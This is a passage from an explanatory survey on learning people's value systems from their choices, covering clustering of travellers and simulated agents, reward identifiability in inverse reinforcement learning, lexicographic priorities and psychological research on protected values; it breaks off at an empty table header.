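Transport researchers have long divided travellers into groups without mentioning values. They usually use a latent class model, which gives each class its own sensitivity to time, price, headway and changes, and gives each person a probability of belonging to each class instead of assigning them to one. Apollo (2025) documents such a model fitted to these 388 people with the same alternating method. Teaching slides from the Choice Modelling Academy (2025) apply a two-class model to a Swiss value-of-time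 study with the same four attributes. One class is much more sensitive to cost, which is consistent with the cost cluster. The value-based model adds a layer of named values between the attributes and the choices, though this layer is least well supported for comfort.

### How much of the weight belongs to comfort

The researchers suspect that comfort gained weight because their labels left 28 per cent of the comfort comparisons open, and in those cases the model could rate whichever route was chosen as the more comfortable one.

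A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the single value system ranks routes by comfort alone, as its weight of 0.99 implies, and correctly predicts all the open cases, which make up 28 per cent of the total. To reach 80.7 per cent overall, it would have to be right in about 73 per cent of the remaining cases, where the labels fixed which route was more comfortable. Passengers therefore chose the train with fewer changes and a better service in nearly three quarters of those cases, whatever its price and travel time. So comfort as the researchers defined it does predict choices, but it's unclear whether its weight should be as high as 0.99, since different weights can fit the same choices. The same doubt applies to the comfort cluster, which contains two thirds of the passengers.

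In an experiment in the supplement, the researchers repeated the fitting with the penalties fixed at 0.01, which shows how much the answer depends on the priority given to the grounding.

| | One cluster | One cluster, fixed penalties | Three clusters | Three clusters, fixed penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 80.7% | 89.5% | 84.5% | 86.4% |
| Coherence, time | 100% | 64.2% | 100% | 91.6% |
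| Coherence, cost | 100% | 89.9% | 100% | 78.8% |
| Coherence, comfort | 100% | 94.9% | 100% | 90.1% |

With fixed penalties, the model predicts more choices, but it does so by distorting what the values mean. In the single-cluster run, the function labelled "time" picked the faster train in only 64 per cent of comparisons. The clusters also changed: 166 people now split their weight between cost and comfort, 149 cared mostly about comfort, and 73 cared almost only about cost. No cluster put more than 0.12 on time, so none matched the earlier group with many business travellers. The finding that a quarter of passengers put time first therefore depends on holding the values' meanings fixed. Fixing them is reasonable, because a weight on "time" is hard to interpret if the time score often favours the slower train.

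### Clusters of agents who act step by step

In the 2026 follow-up, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extend the method from single choices, like those of the train passengers, to Markov decision processes, where the program also has to learn how to behave on behalf of each cluster. A reward can rank the trajectories in a data set correctly and still give high scores to strange behaviour that the data set doesn't contain, and training a policy on that reward will encourage such behaviour. The researchers therefore collect new answers during training, about trajectories that the program has produced.

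The program first fits a grounding and clusters to a fixed set of comparisons, until representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 85 per cent. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. Act in the environment, using the weights of a randomly chosen cluster, and store what happens.
2. At regular intervals, show pairs of stored trajectories to a random selection of agents. Each agent judges which is better overall and which is better on each value.
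3. Reassign the agents and refit the weights and the grounding, as before.
4. Improve the policy under the updated rewards.

A single network learns the policy and takes the weights as an input, so supplying a cluster's weights yields that cluster's policy. The researchers also replaced the clustering index with the ratio of $1-\text{representativeness}$ to $1+\text{conciseness}$, which gives more importance to representativeness. The program minimises this ratio. According to the full version of the paper, the program also now merges two clusters when each weight differs by less than 0.05 between them.

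All the agents in the tests were simulated. This version of Firefighters has five actions, each with a predictable result, and an efficient firefighter finishes in about ten of the 50 steps allowed. The researchers created 15 agents for it, three for each of five value systems. In the Multivalued Car environment, a car drives through a grid of streets to a destination. Reaching it serves achievement, respecting pedestrians serves safety, and avoiding bumpy areas serves comfort. This environment had 28 agents, two for each of 14 value systems. Four fifths of the trajectories in the initial data came from agents following their own value systems with occasional random actions, and the rest were entirely random. The researchers held back half of each agent's comparisons for testing, which was not done in the train study.

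The main baseline was the method from *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, in which a judge compares trajectories under weights that the program supplies. This method doesn't cluster agents, so the researchers gave it a set of evenly spaced weights, assigned each agent to the best-fitting one and dropped those with no agents. They also trained it for longer to make up for having no initial data set. The other baseline was the earlier clustering algorithm, which learns only from fixed data.

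| | Clusters found | Representativeness | Conciseness | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firefighters (5 value systems)** | | | | |
| New method | 4–5 | 96.8% | 0.049 | 0.17 |
| Rival | 2–4 | 92.2% | 0.067 | 1.24 |
| Fixed data | 2 | 91.5% | 0.163 | 46.7 |
| **Multivalued Car (14 value systems)** | | | | |
| New method | 4–6 | 90.8% | 0.044 | 1.52 |
| Rival | 5–9 | 89.0% | 0.031 | 1.78 |
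| Fixed data | 1–5 | 77.1% | 0.051 | 18.6 |

The new method's advantage over the rival method in representativeness is clear in Firefighters and small in the car environment, though it needed fewer clusters there. It also learned the meanings of the values better. The rival's coherence was about ten points lower than the new method's for professionalism, at 86.3 per cent, and about 13 points lower for the car's safety, at 75.0 per cent. In one Firefighters run, the rival kept only two value systems, with professionalism weights of 0 and 0.43, so neither represented agents who put professionalism first. The new method kept four, with weights of 0, 0.32, 0.55 and 1.

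Conciseness was far lower than for the train passengers. The two closest clusters disagreed on only about 5 per cent of comparisons. The researchers suspect that in these environments, especially Firefighters, different weights often imply nearly the same preferences. This would explain why the number of clusters varied from run to run while representativeness hardly changed.

### Maximum utility loss

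Representativeness measures whether the learned value systems rank trajectories as the agents do. Maximum utility loss measures whether the resulting policies serve the agents well. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), which credits the measure to Zintgraf and colleagues, defines it as the most that any user could lose by having to choose from the learned policies instead of the full set of optimal ones. For users who follow a weighted sum, it is

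$$\max_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\pi\in S^*}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}(\pi)\;-\;\max_{\pi\in S}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}(\pi)\Big],$$

where $S^*$ is the optimal set, $S$ the learned set and $\mathbf{A}(\pi)$ the list of average alignment scores that policy $\pi$ achieves. Suppose a navigation program has learned the city route and the back road but not the highway. A driver with an efficiency weight of 0.9 loses nothing, because the city route is that driver's favourite anyway. The driver who loses most has a weight of about 0.45 and gets a total of −1.91 instead of −1.61. The maximum utility loss is therefore 0.30.

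The figures in the table count only the policies of the program's final clusters. In Firefighters, the new method's loss of 0.17 is small compared with the optimal policies' scores, which lie between about 4 and 7.5 on each value. The other method's loss was seven times larger. In the car environment, the losses of 1.52 and 1.78 differed by less than the variation between runs, so neither method was clearly better. When the researchers counted every policy available to each method, the other method's loss there was very slightly lower, at 1.10 against 1.15. The true set of optimal policies for the car environment is unknown, so they measured losses against policies that a standard algorithm had learned from the true rewards.

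The new answers matter because a learned value system can agree with nine out of ten judgements and still be unfit to act on. The algorithm with fixed data reproduced 91.5 per cent of the firefighters' comparisons, almost as many as the rival algorithm, but its policies lost 46.7. The worst actions score −1 on both values, and an episode lasts up to 50 steps, so a loss of this size means the simulated firefighter did something harmful or useless at most steps.

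Even the successful policies were often not optimal. In Firefighters, only 47 per cent of the new method's cluster policies lay exactly on the optimal front, compared with 41 per cent for the rival method, although most of the others came close. In some runs, two clusters with different preferences also ended up with the same policy.

### The number of questions

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider it an advantage that each agent answers only about its own priorities and its own understanding of the values. The drawback is the number of answers required. In the published settings for Firefighters, 11 agents each compare 300 pairs of trajectories every 500 steps, over 200,000 steps. That comes to about 1.3 million answers, or 88,000 for each of the 15 agents, and every answer includes a judgement on each value as well as an overall one. By comparison, the Swiss passengers answered nine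 questions each. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would need far fewer questions, and that their method needs more data from each newcomer than methods that summarise a user in a learned list of numbers.

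## When different value systems explain the same choices

Collecting more answers reduces random error, but it can't separate two value systems that predict the same answers. A value system is identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would single it out. It isn't identifiable if a value's scores and weight can be rescaled together without changing the predicted answers. Holding the grounding fixed removes that problem but leaves several others, which need different remedies.

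### Values that rise and fall together

Suppose every available route scores the same on sustainability as it does on efficiency. A driver with weights of 0.5 on sustainability, 0.3 on comfort and 0.2 on efficiency then makes the same choices as a driver with weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, because the weights on sustainability and efficiency add up to 0.7 for both. The drivers would disagree about an electric car that saves fuel but needs charging stops. If it scores 1 higher than the alternative on sustainability, 1 lower on efficiency and the same on comfort, its total is 0.3 higher for the first driver and 0.7 lower for the second.

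Roadworld comes close to this situation because faster roads save both time and fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran their weight-learning algorithm on ten simulated drivers, including these four.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Recovered weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
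| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The visit-count error was zero in every run, so the recovered weights led to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties. Yet the recovered weights for the first driver, who doesn't care about sustainability, give it about 15 per cent. This mistake shows up only in the last column, which covers random pairs of routes, including many that no driver would choose. The learned grounding had ranked such pairs perfectly when combined with the true weights, so the 5 per cent error rate comes from the recovered weights.

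The average scores of the first driver and the driver with equal weights differ by no more than 0.002 on any of the three values, so the drivers' behaviour reveals little about their value systems.

The recovered weights also depend on where the search starts, because the algorithm stops at the first compatible weights it reaches. The published figures are averages over ten runs, which may explain why the recovered split between sustainability and efficiency was more even than the true one for every driver who weighted them unequally. The good result for the driver with equal weights may therefore be partly luck.

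### Why a noisy chooser reveals more

Correlation doesn't fully explain the first row of the table. Moving weight between sustainability and efficiency would have left comfort at 0.33, but the algorithm put it at 0.405. Another reason is that these drivers always take the best route, so their choices reveal only that the chosen route is at least as good as each alternative.

If a perfect optimiser chooses the highway over the city route and the back road, that choice shows only that its efficiency weight $w$ is between 0.182 and 0.727. Observing the same choice a thousand times does not narrow the range.

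A driver who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more, because the frequency of the mistakes depends on how close the options are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability $p$ of choosing the highway over the city route satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,(0.8-1.1w),$$

where $c$ is the driver's consistency. If $c$ is known to be 10, a driver who takes the highway 92 per cent of the time must have a weight of 0.5, and one who takes it 57 per cent of the time must have a weight of 0.7.

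If $c$ is unknown, the 92 per cent could also come from a much more consistent driver with a weight of 0.7 and a $c$ of about 83. A second pair of routes can distinguish the two drivers. Given the fast and frugal routes from the earlier example, the first driver would take the fast one 8 per cent of the time and the second driver would take it 98 per cent of the time.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. If a judge with this kind of noise compares trajectories of every length, including single steps, unlimited answers determine the reward of every possible step. If the judge never errs, even unlimited answers leave at least the overall scale of the rewards unknown, and in some environments they leave much more undetermined.

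The result depends on the exact form of the noise. For example, if a judge picked the wrong option one time in ten, however large the difference in value, the choices would reveal only the order of the options. The result also requires repeating each question enough times to measure how often the judge picks each option.

The algorithm recovered the simulated firefighters' weights to within 0.002. These firefighters had exactly the kind of noise the model assumes, but their two values also conflicted, so comparing them with the Roadworld drivers doesn't show how much the noise helped.

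### Rewards moved between steps

Researchers who learn a reward for each step, instead of a few weights, face a further ambiguity. Ng and Russell's extreme case, a constant reward, is easy to recognise as useless. Potential shaping is harder to spot. It adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state that is zero where the journey ends.

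Suppose a commuter can turn left and cross a bridge, or turn right and go through a tunnel. The true reward is minus the travel time in minutes, without discounting. The shaped reward uses a potential of 3 at the tunnel entrance and zero everywhere else.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | −5 | −5 |
| Right turn | −8 | −5 |
| Bridge | −10 | −10 |
| Tunnel | −9 | −12 |
| **Left, then bridge** | **−15** | **−15** |
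| **Right, then tunnel** | **−17** | **−17** |
| After a diversion: left, then tunnel | −14 | −17 |
| After a diversion: right, then bridge | −18 | −15 |

Both rewards give each complete journey the same total, so they predict the same choices. Noise in the commuter's choices doesn't help tell them apart, because the gap between the routes is 2 minutes under both. In the last two rows, a diversion sends left-turning traffic to the tunnel and right-turning traffic to the bridge, while each stretch of road still takes the same time. The commuter should now turn left, but the shaped reward is higher for turning right because the learner attached the bonus to the right turn, which no longer leads to the tunnel. Shaping would have stayed harmless if the bonus had moved with the tunnel entrance.

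Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that for a noisy agent with an unlimited horizon, an observer can assign any long-run value to each state and find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the observed policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves $n$ numbers undetermined. A problem with 1,200 states and seven actions, like Firefighters, would have 8,400 unknown rewards and 1,200 undetermined numbers, even if the observer knew the policy perfectly.

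Cao and colleagues showed that the way an agent's behaviour changes as a deadline approaches can determine its reward up to a constant, if the reward stays the same over time and the final payoff is known. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths.

Recent work has extended the negative result and proposed ways to choose one reward from the many that fit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, in very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that occur with probability zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two conventions for picking a single reward, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, though the reward a convention picks may not be correct. *Efficient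 Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward is sparse or has low rank. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, which suits a task with a single goal but not a reward based on fuel or time, since every road uses some of both.

Learning only value weights avoids most of this ambiguity. With a fixed grounding, two sets of weights produce the same noisy behaviour only if the difference between their rewards is a form of shaping. This would happen if one of the values were progress, measured as how much each road reduces the straight-line distance to the destination. Every complete route makes the same total progress, so the driver's choice of route gives no information about the weight on progress.

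### Preferences or mistakes

So far the observer has known how agents turn their values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule for turning any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$, and many pairs produce the same one. Three of them are trivial:

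- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Behaviour also stays the same if the reward's sign is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of any reward it receives. A driver who skilfully saves fuel takes the same roads as one who wants to waste fuel but always picks the route that wastes the least. Observing them in more cities wouldn't help, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour there too. If a program acts on a person's behalf, then whatever policy it follows, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour makes its loss at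 least half the worst possible loss.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann define this as the one that the shortest computer program can describe, and they argue that preferring it doesn't work here. Any planner and reward that fit contain enough information to compute the policy, so they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The trivial pairs add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to that minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of a description.

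They also argue that a realistic description of a person would be much longer. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time.

This last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. The proof shows that the trivial pairs are within a small constant of the minimum, but the true pair could be there too. If the shortest description of someone's behaviour uses their actual goals and habits of thought, the trivial pairs must contain that description too and may be slightly longer. Critics have also asked whether the argument proves too much, because physicists divide what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and trivial divisions are possible there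 as well. But neither reply rules out the pair with reversed signs, which is only a few symbols longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Value system learning makes its own normative assumptions by using labelled groundings and non-negative weights. Together these exclude the driver who wants to waste fuel, who would need a negative weight on sustainability.

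Ordinary errors are harder to exclude. Suppose a driver gives efficiency and sustainability equal weight but notices only half of the fuel the car burns. The driver in effect compares routes using weights of 0.5 for efficiency and 0.25 for sustainability, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. This driver therefore makes the same choices as a well-informed driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

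Installing an accurate fuel gauge could distinguish the misinformed driver from the well-informed one. The misinformed driver would start taking more frugal routes, and the well-informed driver wouldn't change. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) starts from the same problem, that a biased user in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one. It proposes using interventions to tell the two apart, adapting techniques designed to corrupt a learner's rewards.

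Another remedy is to learn how people make mistakes from cases where their goals are known, such as a game with a set objective. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes this approach, on the assumption that people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing goals the researcher doesn't know. In an earlier attempt, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate say in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this attempt ran into significant practical difficulties. They expect every realistic model of human behaviour to be wrong to some degree, and derive conditions for how wrong a model can be before it misleads the observer about the reward.

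*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences and decision errors together, from their choices over repeated rounds with a partner. The possible errors include repeating earlier actions, planning only one step ahead and occasional lapses. The Bayesian method carries uncertainty about these errors into the estimated preferences. If two explanations fit the choices equally well, the method keeps both, and the estimate becomes less certain. However, it considers only the explanations the researchers included.

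### When ambiguity does harm

Not all of this ambiguity needs to be removed. Skalse and colleagues propose checking whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended application. If they do, the ambiguity is harmless for that purpose. The recovered weights are good enough for a navigation program that only has to reproduce the Roadworld drivers' routes on the existing network, but not for reporting how much those drivers care about sustainability.

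A ranking that seems complete can be inadequate when outcomes are uncertain. In the earlier choice between an hour on the subway and a drive of either 40 minutes or three hours, ranking the three times from best to worst doesn't determine which option is better. That depends on how much worse three hours is, which error-free comparisons of guaranteed outcomes may not reveal.

A new environment can also make harmless ambiguity harmful, as the diversion did for the commuter. Skalse and colleagues prove a severe version of this for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Suppose a road is jammed half the time, with a reward of −10 when jammed and −2 when clear. The driver's choices depend only on the average, −6, and rewards of 0 when jammed and −12 when clear would give the same average. If the city cuts jams to one day in ten, the true average rises to −2.8, but the alternative rewards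 predict −10.8. In general, wherever the probabilities change, a learned reward that fits the old data could predict any value. The theorem doesn't apply in this form to the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, where rewards depend only on the current state and action.

Other agents can be part of the environment too. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to recover a player's exact reward. It therefore aims to learn a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses.

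### Observing agents in several settings

Data from a second setting can remove ambiguity before it causes harm. In the commuting example, a single trip after the diversion would be enough, because the true reward predicts a left turn and the shaped reward predicts a right turn.

A change in patience can also reveal the difference. If the commuter discounts the second stretch of road by half, the bridge route leads by 2.5 under the true reward and by only 1 under the shaped reward. A perfect optimiser would take the bridge under both, but a noisy commuter with a consistency of 1 would take it 92 per cent of the time under the true reward and 73 per cent under the shaped one.

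Cao and colleagues proved that two noisy agents with the same reward are enough to determine it up to a constant, if their discount factors or environments differ in the right way. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into one that a computer can check. The test uses a matrix built from the two agents' transition probabilities and discount factors. With $n$ states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank $2n-1$, meaning that it has $2n-1$ linearly independent columns. A grid of 100 states met the condition when the agents' moves went astray with different probabilities, and also when only their discount factors differed.

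Cao and colleagues warn that even when the condition is met, small errors in the estimated policies or transition probabilities can cause large errors in the reward if the equations are close to losing their unique solution.

Some rewards cannot be identified however many agents the researcher observes. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens when part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does. A driver may enjoy sunny days, for example, but no choice of route affects the weather, so their choices cannot reveal that they enjoy them. This ambiguity is often harmless. In a grid where wind pushed the agent, the researchers never identified the full reward, but after observing four agents under different winds they could compute optimal behaviour for other winds, and observing more agents did not help further.

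Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features can make identification possible again. Rolland and colleagues show this with a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With an unrestricted reward, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of output, capital and investment, two environments were enough to recover the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. Value weights also define a weighted sum, but of learned value scores instead of accounting figures.

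These theorems require every demonstrator to have the same reward, which rules out pooling drivers with different value systems. Observing one driver in several cities, or before and after a change to the road network, fits the theory better. But the driver's priorities must then stay the same, and in the kidney-allocation study, many people's weights shifted between sessions.

### Breaking correlations and reporting what remains

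New settings help separate correlated values only if they weaken the correlation. In a second city where fast roads also save fuel, drivers' routes still wouldn't show whether they care about speed or fuel. Such a city fails Cherukuri and Lala's condition that the differences between options must span all the values. A researcher can check this condition before collecting any data by looking at whether some routes are faster but use more fuel than others.

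If real routes don't distinguish between value systems, hypothetical ones can. One error-free choice between a slow, fuel-efficient car and a fast one that uses more fuel is enough to distinguish weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. In Roadworld, a researcher could run the algorithm from many starting points, collect the different weights it returns, and ask drivers about the pairs of routes that those weights rank differently. However, people may not do what they say they would.

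When further questions aren't possible, the researcher can report every set of weights that fits. If sustainability and efficiency are perfectly correlated, an accurate report would assign comfort a weight of 0.3 and the other two values a combined weight of 0.7, without dividing it between them. A Bayesian estimate would give a distribution over the possible splits, but its shape would come entirely from the researcher's starting assumptions, because every split fits the data equally well.

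A program can still use the full range of possible weights to make a decision. Suppose a driver's efficiency weight could be anywhere from 0.182 to 0.727, and the program has to choose between the fast and frugal routes. The frugal route is better for most of that range. Choosing it loses the driver 0.09 if the true weight is at the top of the range, while choosing the fast route loses 0.73 if the true weight is at the bottom. The frugal route is therefore safer, though the driver might prefer the fast one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) addresses the general version of this problem.

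## Priorities that a weighted sum cannot express

The value systems compared so far were all weighted sums, and the difficulty was in finding the right weights. Some priorities don't correspond to any weights. A driver with a lexicographic priority for efficiency takes the more efficient route however small the difference, and considers sustainability only when two routes are exactly equal on efficiency. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. For two lists of scores $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, with the most important value first, $\mathbf{u}$ ranks above $\mathbf{v}$ if for some $k$

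$$u_1=v_1,\;\dots,\;u_{k-1}=v_{k-1}\quad\text{and}\quad u_k>v_k.$$

### When weights can imitate a strict priority

If the list of options is finite, a weighted sum can produce the same ranking. Let $\delta$ be the smallest non-zero difference between any two options on the higher value, and $\Delta$ the largest difference on the lower one. The lower value can never make up for a loss on the higher one if

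$$\frac{w_1}{w_2}>\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Among the city route, the highway and the back road, the smallest difference in efficiency is 0.3 and the largest difference in sustainability is 1.0. Any ratio of efficiency weight to sustainability weight above 3.33 therefore reproduces the efficiency-first ranking. A smaller ratio can be enough when, as here, the two differences come from different pairs of routes. The sustainability weight has to stay above zero so that sustainability can break ties in efficiency.

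The required ratio depends on the options as well as on the driver. If a new route scores −1.81 on efficiency, 0.01 behind the city route, the required ratio rises to at least 100. If efficiency can take any value in a range, the differences can be arbitrarily small and no ratio is large enough.

Replacing the weighted sum with another formula doesn't help, because no single score can represent the ordering. This argument comes from the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose both values range from 0 to 1.

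1. Assume that a function $f$ gives every option a number, and that better options always get higher numbers.
2. For each efficiency level $x$, the option $(x,1)$ is better than $(x,0)$. There is therefore a gap between $f(x,0)$ and $f(x,1)$, and every such gap contains a fraction.
3. If $y$ is greater than $x$, then $(y,0)$ is better than $(x,1)$, so the gap for $y$ lies entirely above the gap for $x$. Each efficiency level therefore has a fraction of its own.
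4. Mathematicians can put all fractions in a numbered list, but not all the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions for all the efficiency levels, so $f$ cannot exist.

### A good fit that fails on the next trip

A computer stores travel times with limited precision, so in practice a large enough ratio does exist, but ordinary data may not reveal how large it has to be. Suppose a researcher observes an efficiency-first driver on three trips and fits an efficiency weight of 0.85. The table gives the scores of the chosen route minus those of the rejected route.

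| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted difference | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | +0.3 | −0.8 | +0.135 | Correct |
| Trip 2 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.275 | Correct |
| Trip 3 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.060 | Correct |
| New trip | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.215 | Wrong |

Raising the weight above 0.952 makes the model fit all four trips, but the new weight will fail on a later trip with a still smaller difference in efficiency. An estimated weight that keeps rising as these differences shrink is therefore a sign of a strict priority.

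The same problem arises with lotteries. Shao and colleagues' search for the odds at which a user becomes indifferent relies on continuity, one of the four axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. If someone prefers $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, continuity requires some mixture of $p$ and $r$ to be exactly as good as $q$. An efficiency-first driver would prefer even a one-in-a-million chance of a faster trip to any gain in sustainability, so the odds would shrink at every step without ever producing indifference. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Hausner's 1954 theorem that, without continuity, the other three axioms still lead to expected scores, but the scores are lists that the person compares lexicographically.

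Safety can be given strict priority by adding an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every plan without that risk. The agent then needs two numbers to compare plans: the probability of staying safe and, when that is equal, the expected reward. In one example, some steps carry a 10 per cent chance of disaster. From one starting point the agent gives up a high reward to take the safer direction, and from another, where both directions are equally safe, it chooses the high reward. But two real roads are hardly ever equally safe, so a car that followed this rule would accept any delay to reduce its crash risk by a billionth, and comfort would almost never affect its choice.

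Even three routes give a continuum of policies if a policy can choose among them at random. Always taking the highway scores −2.1 on efficiency and −1.2 on sustainability. Taking the city route three times in four and the back road otherwise also averages −2.1 on efficiency, but −1.75 on sustainability. Because the two policies tie on efficiency, a weighted sum ranks the highway first only if it gives sustainability a positive weight. But with any positive weight, there are other policies so close on efficiency that the weighted sum ranks them in the wrong order.

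Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. A single reward for each state and action can reproduce a rule's ranking of all policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This excludes lexicographic priority, except in degenerate cases such as two values that always agree. Matching the full ranking is a demanding requirement. For almost any purpose where only the best policy matters, a suitable reward exists, because any given deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. Skalse and Abate use the full ranking because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

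### Balanced options that no weights select

Weighted sums also fail for some people who want a compromise. Suppose that another journey offers these three routes.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, efficiency weight 0.3 | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −1.0 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Ring road | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Country lane | −3.0 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −2.4 |

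The ring road is on the Pareto front, because each of the other routes is worse on one value. But no weights select it, because its total is always −2.2 and the better of the other two totals is never below −2.0. A driver who wants to avoid doing badly on either value would still take it, because its worst score is −2.2 and the worst score of each other route is −3.0. This driver would seem confused to a researcher fitting weights, because choosing the ring road over the motorway requires an efficiency weight below 0.4, and choosing it over the country lane requires one above 0.6.

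A weighted sum can be defended if the driver makes the trip often, because alternating between the motorway and the lane averages −2.0 on both values, which is better than the ring road on both. This defence doesn't apply to someone who makes the trip once or who cares about how every trip turns out. A driver who wants to keep the worse of two running totals as high as possible also has to remember which value has done worse so far. As Skalse and Abate point out, the best choice may then depend on past rewards, and an ordinary reward does not depend on those.

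### Thresholds

A strict priority is implausible when the difference is a few seconds. A tolerance can relax it by letting the lower value decide among options that are nearly the best on the higher one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this for policies by keeping all those within a set distance of the best on the first objective, then comparing the remaining policies on the second, and so on. With a tolerance of 0.4 on efficiency, a driver choosing among the three original routes discards the back road and takes the highway, which is more sustainable than the city route.

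Now suppose a toll road opens that scores −1.6 on efficiency and −3.0 on sustainability. The highway is 0.5 behind it and drops out, so the driver switches to the city route. The toll road has changed the driver's choice between the two older routes, even though the driver doesn't take it. A weighted sum can't produce this switch, because each route's total depends only on its own scores.

Applying the tolerance to one pair at a time can lead to cycles. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, consider three options that score (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2), with the higher-priority value listed first. Suppose that differences of up to 1 count as ties and the person makes no errors. The first option beats the second and the second beats the third, both times on the lower-priority value. But the third beats the first on the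 higher-priority value, where the gap is 1.2.

A floor is another kind of threshold. The higher-priority value comes first until it reaches a required level, and any amount above that level doesn't count. For example, a doctor might insist on an average white blood cell count of at least 5 during cancer treatment and then aim for the smallest tumour. Capping the count at 5 turns this into a lexicographic rule, which compares treatments by capped count first and by tumour size only when those counts are equal.

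### People who refuse to trade

Psychologists have studied whether people have such priorities. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, describe absolute values that people resist trading against others, particularly economic ones. In their theory, a protected value expresses a rule about actions that applies whatever the consequences. They therefore predict that people who hold one will care little about the amount of harm and feel personally obliged not to cause it.

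Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, measured refusal by interviewing 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. They asked whether each action was acceptable if it led to great enough benefits, or never acceptable however great the benefits. Overall, 57 per cent of the answers were "never", ranging from 28 per cent for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins to 90 per cent for a company dumping its trash in a river.

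The interviewer then asked for benefits that might justify the actions. Students thought of such a benefit for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but withdrew only about a tenth of their refusals. In a later experiment, some participants had to find counterexamples for half of the items. The share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and went from 46 to 47 per cent on the rest.

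Another experiment tested strict priority more directly by varying the probability of harm. Forty-nine people decided whether to approve genetically engineered wheat that might have side effects, such as fatal allergic reactions or the extinction of a wild plant. The table gives approval rates when the benefit was certain. People who said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm were generally counted as having a protected value.

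| Probability of harm | Cases with a protected value | Cases without one |
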